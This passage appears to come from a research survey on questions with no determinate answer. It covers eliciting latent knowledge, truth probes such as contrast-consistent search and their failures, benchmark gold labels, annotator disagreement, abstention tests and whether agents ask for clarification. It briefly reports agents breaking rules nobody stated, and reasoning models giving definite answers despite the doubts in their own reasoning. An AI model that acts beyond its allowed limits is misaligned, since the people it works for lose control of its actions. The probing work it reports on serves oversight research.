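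*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to the 2021 proposal, raises a more general objection. It considers a method that learns from easy cases, never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", and always gets at least one new case right. Developers could add that case to the easy ones and run the method again. If they could keep doing this, they might eventually cover every case, however strange. But people extend their concepts to strange cases according to their purposes, and a set of plain facts about diamonds does not contain those purposes. Stopping before the cases become strange would not avoid the problem, because where to stop also depends on what people care about.

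The discussion beneath it gives the example of a robot surgeon that turns a dog into its exact mirror image. The dog's organs all work, but its body cannot use any food on Earth, so it will starve. But a mirror-image diamond would still suit its owner. A reporter that has learned to ignore movement and rotation needs some way to determine that reflection matters for the dog's health but not for the diamond's presence. "Will the dog be able to eat?" is a determinate question whose answer would reveal the danger, but the owner would have to think to ask it. "Is the dog healthy?" would seem unambiguous to someone who knew nothing about mirror-image biology, so it would pass the training program's test, which depends on what a human thinks is unambiguous.

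Several commenters replied that the argument is wrong to include ambiguous cases. One suggested that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" and that the planner could then choose only plans for which the answer was clearly "yes". This deals with the sedation plan if the reporter classifies it as a borderline case. The commenter admitted that it might be impossible to test whether a case is ambiguous. But answering "healthy" too often would be worse than answering "ambiguous" too often, because the first error could lead to people being harmed and the second would lose some good plans. A developer could therefore set a cautious threshold without knowing exactly where the ambiguity begins.

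### A question about nothing in the model

Friedl and colleagues make the restriction part of their mathematics. They represent the world as a set of variables, such as temperature, rainfall and sunshine, with arrows showing which ones affect which. These diagrams, called causal influence diagrams, also contain the model's decisions and the reward it receives. The model's beliefs form another diagram of the same kind. Each question names one variable, and each answer gives a value for it. An answer y about a variable Y is honest if no other value seems more probable to the model, given what it has observed:

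P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ

A model that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2 is honest if it says that the sun is shining. It need not mention the other possibilities, because "Eliciting latent knowledge" treats a question as a request for the model's best guess.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the world and the model's beliefs contain the same variables, and that a question always refers unambiguously to one of them. A question about miasma breaks this assumption. A model that explains flu by viruses may have no variable for miasma, in which case none of "yes", "no" or "there is no such thing" counts as honest under the definition. They list this as a limitation and leave for future research what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world.

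A vague question can cause problems even if the variable exists. Suppose "same chair" is a variable with the values "yes" and "no". The model has to give each value a probability, even if it knows the history of every screw and has nothing left to find out. Both answers are honest if the probabilities are 50% each, but only one is honest if they are 51% and 49%, even though the model has learned nothing new about the chair. Developers could add "borderline" as a third value, but they would have to decide which chairs it covers.

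The formalisation also leaves out most of the "why" questions that Christiano and colleagues use in border cases, because it covers questions about the values of variables but not about which variables cause which. Developers could partly work around this by adding a variable for each suspicious event, such as "someone replaced the chair between 7:05 and 7:06". But they would have to think of each event in advance, and the original worry was that an AI system might do something no human had thought of.

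## Truth probes: statements that are neither true nor false

Researchers have built and tested truth probes, which are a simpler version of the reporter that Christiano and colleagues hoped to add to a model. As a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model treats the sentence as true. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

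Researchers usually set the weights by training the probe on sentences they have labelled true or false, so they need sentences they can label with confidence. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) used "simple, unambiguous true/false statements" and had no label for borderline cases. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) kept that restriction but used the model's yes-or-no answer to each statement as its label, which also left no label for borderline cases.

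### A loss that favours confident probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses pairs made up of a statement and its negation. The probe gives each half a probability of being true, and training reduces this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

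loss = [p(statement) − (1 − p(negation))]² + [smaller of p(statement) and p(negation)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet that condition by assigning 0.5 to every statement and its negation, so the second term rewards confidence. Burns and colleagues also interpret the second term as the law of excluded middle, which they state as "every statement must be either true or false". To get a final answer, they average p(statement) and 1 − p(negation).

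| p(statement) | p(negation) | First term | Second term | Loss | Final probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 50% |

The bottom row would describe a chair with half its parts replaced, if neither "It is the same chair" nor "It is not the same chair" has much support. This row has the highest loss in the table, but its final probability is the same as in the row above, so a user who saw only that probability could not tell the two cases apart.

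CCS trains only the probe and leaves the language model's weights fixed, so it doesn't teach the model to settle borderline cases. But it can select the wrong probe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training pairs are about half-repaired chairs. One probe gets the other 900 right and assigns a probability of 0.1 to both statements in every chair pair, for an average loss of 0.065. Another gets the same 900 right and confidently calls a chair "the same" whenever it has its original seat. Its loss is zero, so training selects it. An annotator's arbitrary habit could mislead a reporter in the same way, but CCS has this problem even without an annotator.

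Burns and colleagues designed CCS for questions with "a well-defined answer" and left less clear-cut cases to future work. On ten datasets of suitable questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% when they asked the models directly. Putting wrong answers at the start of the prompt lowered one model's direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a probe could find information missing from a model's answers.

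### Finding something other than truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS on simple facts and their negations. The probes achieved a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible. In two of the three layers tested, they had mostly learned to detect the word "not". In the model's last layer, their average score was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. These scores satisfy the loss almost perfectly without tracking whether the sentences are true.

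They also object more generally that logical consistency cannot single out truth. A probe for whether a statement is "true and commonly believed" would pass the same test, because the probabilities that it is and that it isn't also add up to 1. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) cites a related theoretical result that every CCS probe has an arbitrary counterpart with an identical loss.

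Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that more extreme scores lower the loss. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, but 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards the extremes even if the model only slightly favours one side, so the scores cannot show how unsettled a question is.

Using labels avoids these problems but creates another. Researchers have to leave out sentences such as "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices", because people would dispute any label. Without such sentences in the data, a probe that detected "true or ambiguous" would do as well as one that detected truth. If half of a chair's parts had been replaced, the probe for "true or ambiguous" might classify both "This is the same chair" and "This is a different chair" as true.

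Later work has answered some of the criticism. Levinstein and Herrmann's labelled probes were right on 83% of scientific facts but only 41% of negated ones in the model's last layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that this failure depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple positive statements misclassified almost all negated ones in layers 4 to 10 but worked well on both in the middle layers. Probes face a harder problem when another feature stands out more than truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a fix, but *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that it did not appreciably help when the prompt mentioned a professor's opinion. These studies mostly test whether a probe can find the truth value of a statement that has one.

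### Adding a "neither" label

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give probes a third label, "neither". They argue that earlier work relied on three flawed assumptions:

- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one scale. A statement that the model cannot assess then has to land somewhere on that scale, often near one end.
- The researchers' labels match what the model has learned. A model that has never encountered the city of Bissau has no view on which country it is in, even though the researchers know.
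- The last word or punctuation mark carries the signal. The information may instead appear earlier, as soon as the sentence names the country.

The method trains separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" on every word of a sentence, then combines the scores into three probabilities. The tests covered 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters and used some 22,700 statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. About 6,250 of these were "neither" statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

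The older two-label probes often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false, even though the researchers had given them a way to abstain. The new probe performed better, including on subjects it had not seen in training. Its directions for "true" and "false" were nearly independent rather than opposite. They scored 1.93 on a measure that equals 1 when both lie on a single line and 2 when they are fully independent.

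The researchers then shifted the models' activations along the "true" direction to see whether correct words became more likely than random ones. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations for the new probe, compared with 0.16 for a simple two-label probe. Another two-label probe reached 0.41 but did not work well across subjects. The models therefore seem to use the information that the new probe finds.

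A statement counts as "neither" here if the model's knowledge gives too little support both to it and to its negation. The label describes the model's ignorance, not the absence of a fact, so it could also apply to a claim about a hidden coin toss. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list contested and underspecified claims among the statements that need a third label, but they tested only statements with invented names. They acknowledge that researchers still need to check whether these are good substitutes for ambiguous or context-dependent statements. A probe could do well on the invented names by detecting that they are unfamiliar, which would not help with a question about a half-replaced chair, where every word is familiar.

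*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating a model's ignorance of a fact from the absence of any fact. It compares invented statements with fictional ones, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." A model has probably been trained on a good deal of text about Bikini Bottom, but there is no such city. In tests of 21 models, the researchers treated a group of these statements as true and counted how many factually true statements each model then stopped accepting.

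When Dies and colleagues put invented statements in the prompt, the median model abandoned just over half of the true city statements. With fictional statements in the prompt, it abandoned only 17% to 27%. When they instead relabelled the statements and retrained a probe, the probe abandoned fewer than 2% in either case. The difference between invented and fictional statements therefore strongly affected the models' answers but barely affected the probes. The probes separated true statements from all others, so the experiment does not show whether activations distinguish fiction from the unknown. In an exploratory analysis, 12 of the 21 models abandoned borderline classifications such as "A violin is a string".

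### Plural sentences with all the facts supplied

A statement can lack a truth value even when a model has every relevant fact. Suppose a card has five hearts on it, three red and two not. "The hearts were red" isn't true, and neither is "The hearts weren't red." Linguists call this a truth-value gap. By contrast, "All the hearts were red" is false and "Not all the hearts were red" is true.

Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Neither True nor False*, turned 100 such scenarios into 1,000 test items and gave them to seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models could answer "true", "false" or "neither". The researchers avoided "unknown" because a statement that is neither true nor false lacks a truth value even though the text supplies all the facts.

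The models handled the sentences with "all" and "not all" almost perfectly, but they answered "neither" to both of the other sentences in only 5% of scenarios on average, and the best model did so in 15%. They answered "neither" to 40% of the positive sentences but called 84% of the negated ones false. The table shows the results of changing the prompt.

| Prompt | Both sentences "neither" | Both sentences "false" |
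|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 5% | 38% |
| Explains the rule for plural sentences | 11% | 53% |
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning | 1% | 55% |
| Asks for a list of the group's members first | 14% | 32% |

Models varied widely around the averages. Explaining the rule raised the rate at which one model answered "neither" for both sentences from 1% to 56%, but it made another call both sentences false 99% of the time. Listing the members failed completely for one model, which then got the easy questions wrong too.

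The models' written reasoning suggests why they answered "false". Of the explanations for calling a positive sentence false, 92% restated it with a word such as "all". For example, one model took "The dogs barked" to mean that all the dogs barked. For negated sentences, about half of such explanations restated the sentence as a claim that something was true of none of the group. Nakshbandi and colleagues conclude that the models know what would make each sentence true but treat anything that isn't true as false.

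The mistake is understandable, because 23 of 25 adults in an earlier experiment that allowed only two answers rejected both the positive and the negated sentence. A model trained on people's writing may use "false" loosely to mean "not true". The models tested are also much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. The experiment on models measured their answers, not their activations, so a model could represent the gap internally and still answer "false".

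A probe could check this, but CCS would be the wrong one to use. Neither of the two sentences about hearts is true, even though they look like opposites, so an accurate probe would give both a low score and get a high CCS loss. Pairing "All the hearts were red" with "Not all the hearts were red" would avoid the problem.

### Political, moral and underspecified statements

Canavan and colleagues tested more directly how these methods handle contested statements. They mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political claims that, in their view, nobody could objectively mark right or wrong, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores and political claims scores in between.

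They measured how much of the variation in all the scores came from the mathematics. If both kinds of statement have the same average score and are equally spread out, this share is 50%. If the political scores are only half as spread out, it rises to 80%. Every method that used no labels for these statements stayed below 60%, including CCS and several ways of prompting the model. Some of these methods separated right from wrong solutions well but gave about equally confident scores to politics and arithmetic.

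A comparison probe trained with a target of 0.5 for political claims did much better. This shows that developers can teach a probe to give intermediate scores, although this one may simply have learned to recognise political text. Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture was unrealistic and that some methods separated statements by dataset. The target of 0.5 also assumes an answer to the philosophical dispute. A moral realist could accept a score of 0.5 as a measure of the model's uncertainty but not as evidence that the claims have no truth value.

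Probes can also fail on political statements that do have a right answer. In another experiment, the researchers tested whether the methods could identify which of politicians' statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods tracked whether a statement was left-wing or right-wing more closely than whether it was correct. A confident score on a contested statement might therefore reflect its political leaning.

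Studies of moral statements have mostly looked for properties other than truth. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained six probes for categories such as harm and fairness, then examined dilemmas in which these conflict. It concluded that a model "represents moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". This is consistent with activations recording a conflict without settling it, but it does not show whether the model treats the dilemma as having an answer. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found components in 14 models that influence how the models complete prompts ending in "is morally". Copying a component's output from one prompt to another changed the moral answer. This helps explain how a model reaches a verdict, but a model can reach one whether or not the question has a right answer.

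These methods can also fail when a question is underspecified. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method that searches for labels that are mutually consistent according to a model. The researchers secretly counted poems that mentioned the sun as better, but asked only which of two poems was better. As they expected, the method did no better than guessing. It still produced labels, so a developer without the researchers' answers would have had no sign that the question omitted the standard for judging the poems.

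### Could a probe tell ignorance from the absence of an answer?

An AI system that doesn't know something should look for evidence, while one facing a borderline case should ask what standard to use. A middling probe score doesn't distinguish these cases. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add that the probe may also be poor at reading the model.

The plural sentences suggest a better test because the same sentence can fall into any of the four categories, depending only on the information before it.

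| Text before "The hearts were red" | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Five hearts were drawn on the card. | Unknown |
| Three of them were red and two were not. | No truth value |
| Every one of them was red. | True |
| None of them were red. | False |

Researchers could train a probe on these four labels and then test it on other kinds of sentence. For "The man is tall", the text could omit his height, give a borderline height such as 1.8 metres, or make him clearly tall or clearly short. A probe that had only learned to detect mixed groups would fail this test. It would also fail on "All the hearts were red", which is false when only three of the five hearts are red.

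Even if the probe scored well, the model might contain the information without using it. To test this, researchers could shift the activations towards "unknown" and see whether the model asks for the colours of the hearts. Shifting them towards "no truth value" should instead make it explain that no further fact about the hearts would settle the matter. If both changes made the model equally hesitant, the probe would probably have found a general signal of doubt. A failure would be harder to interpret because, as Burns and colleagues note, a probe can work only if the model is actively evaluating whether a statement is true, and it may not be doing so.

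Even a successful probe would show only how a model classifies a question. Philosophers who believe that "tall" has an exact but unknowable boundary would say a model was wrong if it labelled a height of 1.8 metres "no truth value". The meat question is harder still because researchers have no agreed moral fact to give the model, whereas they can tell it the colours of the hearts and check that the label changes from "unknown" to "true". If the label for the meat question stayed at "no truth value" however much the model read about farms, an anti-realist would expect that result. A realist could reply that the model had learned the label from people who write as if such questions have no answer.

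## Benchmarks: scoring against one correct label

Developers mostly judge models by their answers to benchmark questions. Each question usually has one gold label, the answer that is scored as correct. This scoring method requires questions with one right answer, so benchmark makers remove or relabel many of the others before testing any model.

### How disputed questions drop out

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, an early benchmark with more than 130,000 examples of moral judgments. Its design excluded many disputed questions. For one part of the benchmark, the researchers asked workers to write one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does something not clearly wrong. The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

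The researchers removed other disputed questions during checking. For most of the tasks, five more workers labelled each example, and it was kept only if at least four agreed. The longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person posting was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. Where a few people still disagreed, the majority's answer became the gold label.

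Requiring four out of five to agree is a weaker filter than it seems. If a population splits 60 to 40 on a scenario, at least four of five people picked at random will still agree 42% of the time. In about a fifth of those cases, they will agree on the minority's answer. The rule for Reddit posts is much stricter.

Hendrycks and colleagues excluded dilemmas because they wanted to test models on moral judgments that most people share. When ten workers in India relabelled each of the short scenarios, their majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspected that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms.

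Factual benchmarks also contain questions with no determinate answer, usually because the question leaves something out. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) takes its title from a question that doesn't say which championship, which year or how to measure wealth. The paper used a language model to look for such questions in existing benchmarks, and classified about 16% of TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark from 2017, and more than half of FRAMES, a newer benchmark, as underspecified. Models scored higher on versions of the questions that supplied the missing details but kept the same gold answers. Some of the earlier "errors" were therefore probably reasonable answers to a different reading of the question, although the added details may also have served as clues.

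Some newer benchmarks score answers against a list of criteria. *When and What to Ask* (2026) describes AskBench, which turns ordinary question-and-answer pairs into conversations. A simulated user reveals some information only if the model asks for it, and a checklist records which missing points the model failed to cover. This tests more than a single reply does, but each conversation still has one correct final answer, taken from the original pair. Rubrics written by experts can also filter out disagreement, as happened with PRBench's legal and financial criteria.

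### Asking 100 people instead of five

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) tested how much annotators disagree on items that benchmarks score against one correct label. In natural language inference, an annotator reads a short text and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Two popular benchmarks, SNLI and MNLI, used the majority label from five annotators as the correct answer. The researchers picked about 3,100 items on which only three of the five had agreed and collected 100 new labels for each. They did the same for 1,532 items from a third benchmark, αNLI, where the task is to choose which of two events better explains a story and each item originally had one label. The resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, has 464,500 labels.

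The label chosen by the majority of the 100 new annotators differed from the old label on 25% of the SNLI items, 32% of the MNLI items and 11% of the αNLI items. One SNLI text describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the original five annotators thought it was definitely correct that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither", so the extra labels corrected a bad gold label. For another item, the extra labels showed that no single label was good. The text describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people called this definitely correct and fifty chose "neither".

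The first two percentages would be much lower for whole benchmarks, because the researchers chose items with low agreement. The changes they found amount to about 4% of the items in the full SNLI development set and about 5% in the full MNLI development set.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. Annotators had to pass a test on items with near-unanimous answers, and the researchers kept including such items in the work and blocked people who did badly on them. A separate group of 100 annotators closely reproduced the original proportions on a sample of items. The average distance between the two groups' proportions was 0.04 to 0.07, where 0 means identical, while no model got below 0.21. But this agreement doesn't show that individuals held firm views, since two groups of 100 people tossing coins would also produce similar proportions.

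The accuracy of BERT and related models, which are tiny by current standards, fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Even a much better model would struggle to predict which label happened to get a few more votes in a nearly even split. Nie and colleagues question whether improving scores on such items is worthwhile, and propose scoring models against the full distribution of votes.

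### Scoring against the votes

Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 in favour of "yes". Under majority scoring, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 99% and a model that gives it 60% are both right. One way to score them against the votes is cross-entropy, where lower is better. If p is the probability that the model gives to "yes", then

cross-entropy = −[0.6 × ln p + 0.4 × ln(1 − p)]

The confident model gets 1.85, mostly because it gave only 1% to an answer that 40% of people chose. The other model gets 0.67, the best possible score for this item. The table also includes a third model that leans very slightly towards "no", and a simpler measure, Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the gaps between predicted and actual shares.

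| Model's probability of "yes" | Majority scoring | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Right | 1.85 | 0.78 |
| 60% | Right | 0.67 | 0 |
| 49% | Wrong | 0.70 | 0.22 |

Majority scoring fails the model in the bottom row, even though its prediction is far closer to the votes than the confident model's.

Cross-entropy has its own drawbacks. A perfect prediction scores 0.67 on this item but 0 on a unanimous one, so a model's average depends partly on how divided the annotators were. A model that gives "yes" 100% gets an infinite penalty if even one annotator chose "no". In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) dropped cross-entropy from their competition on learning from disagreement, citing earlier research showing that it behaves counterintuitively. They used Manhattan distance for categories. For ratings on a scale, they used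 a measure that, when the correct rating is 5, penalizes a prediction of 4 less than a prediction of 1.

Fifteen teams entered the competition, which had four datasets covering irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and natural language inference. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and the other was to predict which label each annotator would choose. The three best teams overall predicted the annotators' choices first and then added them up to get the distribution.

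Success depended heavily on how much the systems could learn about each annotator. The irony dataset has 506 annotators, and the best system predicted their individual labels wrongly 28.9% of the time, only slightly better than the 31.6% error rate from always guessing the most common label. The paraphrase dataset has only four annotators, who rated every item and explained their ratings. The best system's average error on this dataset was 8% of the scale, compared with 36% for the same guessing strategy.

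*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the winning system. Examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped it a great deal, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition does not show that a system could predict the judgments of new annotators.

A small number of votes is also a rough target. If 60% of a population would say "yes", the share in a random sample of five people will typically be off by about 22 percentage points. With 100 people, the typical error is about five points. Items in the irony dataset have about five annotators on average, so a model that predicted the population's split perfectly would still score poorly on many items.

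### What a vote share leaves out

Even a precise vote share measures only opinion. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 on each of these questions:

- Does this ten-page contract include a late fee? (It does, on page nine, and 40% of the annotators stopped reading before then.)
- Is a half-replaced chair still the same chair?
- Is the shorter of two summaries better? (Annotators imagined different readers.)
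- Is it wrong to eat meat?

A model that gave 60% to "yes" every time would get a perfect score. But a model that reads the contract to the end should be nearly certain of the answer, and scoring it against the votes would penalise that certainty. For the summaries, the model should ask who the reader is. On the meat question, a moral realist would say that the 60% describes the annotators' views and may be a poor guide to the answer.

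Asking annotators for reasons can separate some of these cases. Leonardelli and colleagues took one of their datasets from VariErr, a project in which four annotators labelled 500 items and gave 1,933 explanations for their labels. The annotators then judged whether each explanation supported its label, making 7,732 judgments. If an annotator no longer accepts their own label after seeing the others' explanations, the label was probably a mistake. If all four accept two different labels, the item probably has more than one reasonable reading.

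The competition used only the labels and explanations from the first round, so its scores don't distinguish mistakes from legitimate differences. The second round would also be less informative about eating meat, since a verdict of "not valid" could mean either that the other side's explanation contains an error or that the person judging it gives animals' interests a different weight.

### Clear and ambiguous moral scenarios

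*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) puts dilemmas in a separate set instead of discarding them. Its MoralChoice survey has 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones. In one ambiguous scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The researchers gave each scenario to 28 models in six different wordings and recorded how often each model chose each action.

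Most models usually chose the commonsense action in clear scenarios and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. But seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, favored one action over the other by about 80 to 20 on average in the ambiguous scenarios. Four commercial models from three companies also tended to agree on which action to prefer. For instance, all four usually refused to help the mother die. ETHICS could not have revealed this pattern because it avoids the topic.

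Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences caused the agreement. That would fit the way RLHF can turn a modest majority among annotators into a nearly certain answer. These models are now very old, so the result is weak evidence of how current ones behave.

It is also unclear whether the models did anything wrong. For the clear scenarios, the researchers asked three annotators whether one action was clearly preferable and followed the majority. They built the ambiguous set by writing 100 scenarios, generating more with a language model, and removing duplicates and incoherent ones. In one reported scenario, a friend has won a promotion by taking credit for a colleague's work and won't admit it. The four models preferred telling the colleague to keeping quiet, and many people would find that choice fairly easy. Even in a real dilemma, a consistent choice isn't necessarily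 a mistake, although nearly everyone would then get the same advice, as with the holiday question.

### Tests that reward declining to answer

Another approach is to make "no definite answer" the correct response. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets into a benchmark of more than 35,000 questions, including answerable ones so that a model cannot do well by declining everything. It identifies six situations in which a model should abstain, two of which share a row in this table.

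| Reason to abstain | Example | Most helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or unclear intent | What dose should a dog get at 5 mg per kilogram? | Ask what the dog weighs |
| Answer depends on one's viewpoint | Is it wrong to eat meat? | Explain the main views |
| Nobody knows the answer | How many people will live on Earth in 2300? | Say that it is unknown |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | Point out that he won only one |
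| Information may be out of date | Who won last week's match? | Look it up |

The dosage example comes from *AbstentionBench*. Only the top two rows involve questions that may lack a determinate answer, but the benchmark gives every question in the table the same label. A reply passes if it avoids a definitive answer, whether by asking for the dog's weight, adding a caveat or just saying "I don't know". A small language model grades the replies, and its grades matched human judgments 88% of the time.

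*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trained a model to write "I don't know" in a fixed format when it should abstain, then tested it on 8,220 prompts from the benchmark, 44.7% of them unanswerable. The paper notes that the benchmark has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. Under the unanswerable label, "I don't know" therefore counts as a correct reply to a moral dilemma, a question with a missing weight and an unsolved scientific problem, although it gives the user little help with any of them.

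The moral dilemmas in the benchmark include scenarios from MoralChoice. Some models had refused to answer a few of these in the 2023 survey, so Scherrer and colleagues told the models not to reply that they couldn't answer moral questions. The survey used definite answers as data, while Kirichenko and colleagues count a definite answer to such a scenario as a failure.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. These two often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer. The researchers suggest that rewarding only correct answers during training teaches models to always give an answer.

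Later work reports similar results. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions, though they did very well on solvable ones. Further training made models better at noticing missing information, but they still often answered anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that rewarding models for efficient reasoning can reduce the problem.

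Some abstention tests don't involve indeterminate questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. In one version, the right option was replaced with another wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice, even though the source paper still contained the answer. This is a useful test of whether a model notices that the answer isn't listed, but it doesn't test whether the model recognises that a question has no answer. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) tries to distinguish uncertainty caused by the question from uncertainty caused by the model's own limits.

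### Whether models ask for missing information

When a question is underspecified, the best response is often to ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but no model sought clarification more than about 5% of the time when simply asked the question.

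Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity without showing it. But many models also called clear questions ambiguous, some more than 60% of the time, which weakens the evidence for recognition. All ten models were from older generations, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5.

Newer models ask more often when they work as agents, but they vary widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on 100 sessions per model in which the instructions for an office task left something out and the model had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question after 43% of its actions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 50%, by which time they might have done a lot of work on a wrong assumption.

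*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents get no clarification. The researchers took 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions, and removed parts of the instructions or made them ambiguous. They ran five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and context). A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task without breaking its rules.

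| Part of the instructions changed | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Rules about what the agent may do | 33.7% | 0.0% |

With complete instructions, agents succeeded 76.5% of the time. They asked for clarification in about 9% to 11% of runs with three of the harnesses but in 27% with the fourth, so the software around the model can matter as much as the model.

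These figures depend on a hidden gold label. Huang and colleagues always judged the result by the original task, even after removing the details that defined it. In one case, they replaced a request to count the lines in a file with a request for a suitable summary, so an agent that wrote a good summary of another kind would fail. The 0% has a similar explanation. The agents broke rules that nobody had stated, though a careful agent might have guessed that some material was off limits.

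Agents that asked got no reply, so a sensible question could also lead to a failed run. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the results of those runs with the same system's results on complete instructions. When the goal was missing, the success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When rules were missing, it rose only to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked about rules they had no reason to suspect existed.

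A benchmark that scores whether an agent asks for clarification still needs a gold label. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an online shopping test in which researchers deleted words such as "black" and "leather" from some requests, labelled those requests underspecified, and scored agents on whether they asked for clarification. But a real shopper who doesn't mention a colour may not care about it, and would find the question annoying. Whether an agent should ask depends on how much the missing detail matters to that person and how bad a wrong guess would be. Some cases will be borderline here too, and the label doesn't allow for them.

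### Whether to leave disputed questions out

The main reason to exclude disputed questions is that a test needs a stable score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions that each divide the population 60 to 40, and its makers label each one by the majority vote of five random annotators. With new annotators, about 43 labels would change. A model that always gave the more popular answer would get about 68 right, give or take five depending only on who labeled the questions, so small differences between models on those questions would mean very little.

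Excluding such questions also has a moral advantage over using majority labels. A majority label on the meat question would reward models for taking one side, as a one-sided rubric would.

When a benchmark leaves out questions without a clear answer, nobody learns how models behave on them, even though people ask them. Users want advice about dying parents and dishonest friends, and a high score on clear cases doesn't show that a model will handle these well. The clear questions also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach perfect. Nie and colleagues had already found in 2020 that most of the errors the best models shared were on items with low human agreement.

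Benchmark makers can include both questions with a right answer and questions without one if they report separate scores. Hendrycks and colleagues did this on a small scale, with about 1,000 Reddit posts on which 40% to 60% of voters thought the poster was in the wrong. They gave these posts no right-or-wrong label and tested whether models were less certain about them than about clear cases. In random pairs of one disputed post and one clear case, the three models were less certain about the disputed post only 56% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

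"Do people disagree about this?" has a determinate answer even if the underlying moral question has none, so a test of this kind can have a stable score. But it rewards a model only for detecting the dispute, regardless of what the model then tells the user. Neither set includes posts on which between 60% and 95% of voters agreed, so the test omits the cases that require a judgment about how much attention to give a substantial minority.

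## Written rules for answering contested questions, and tests of them

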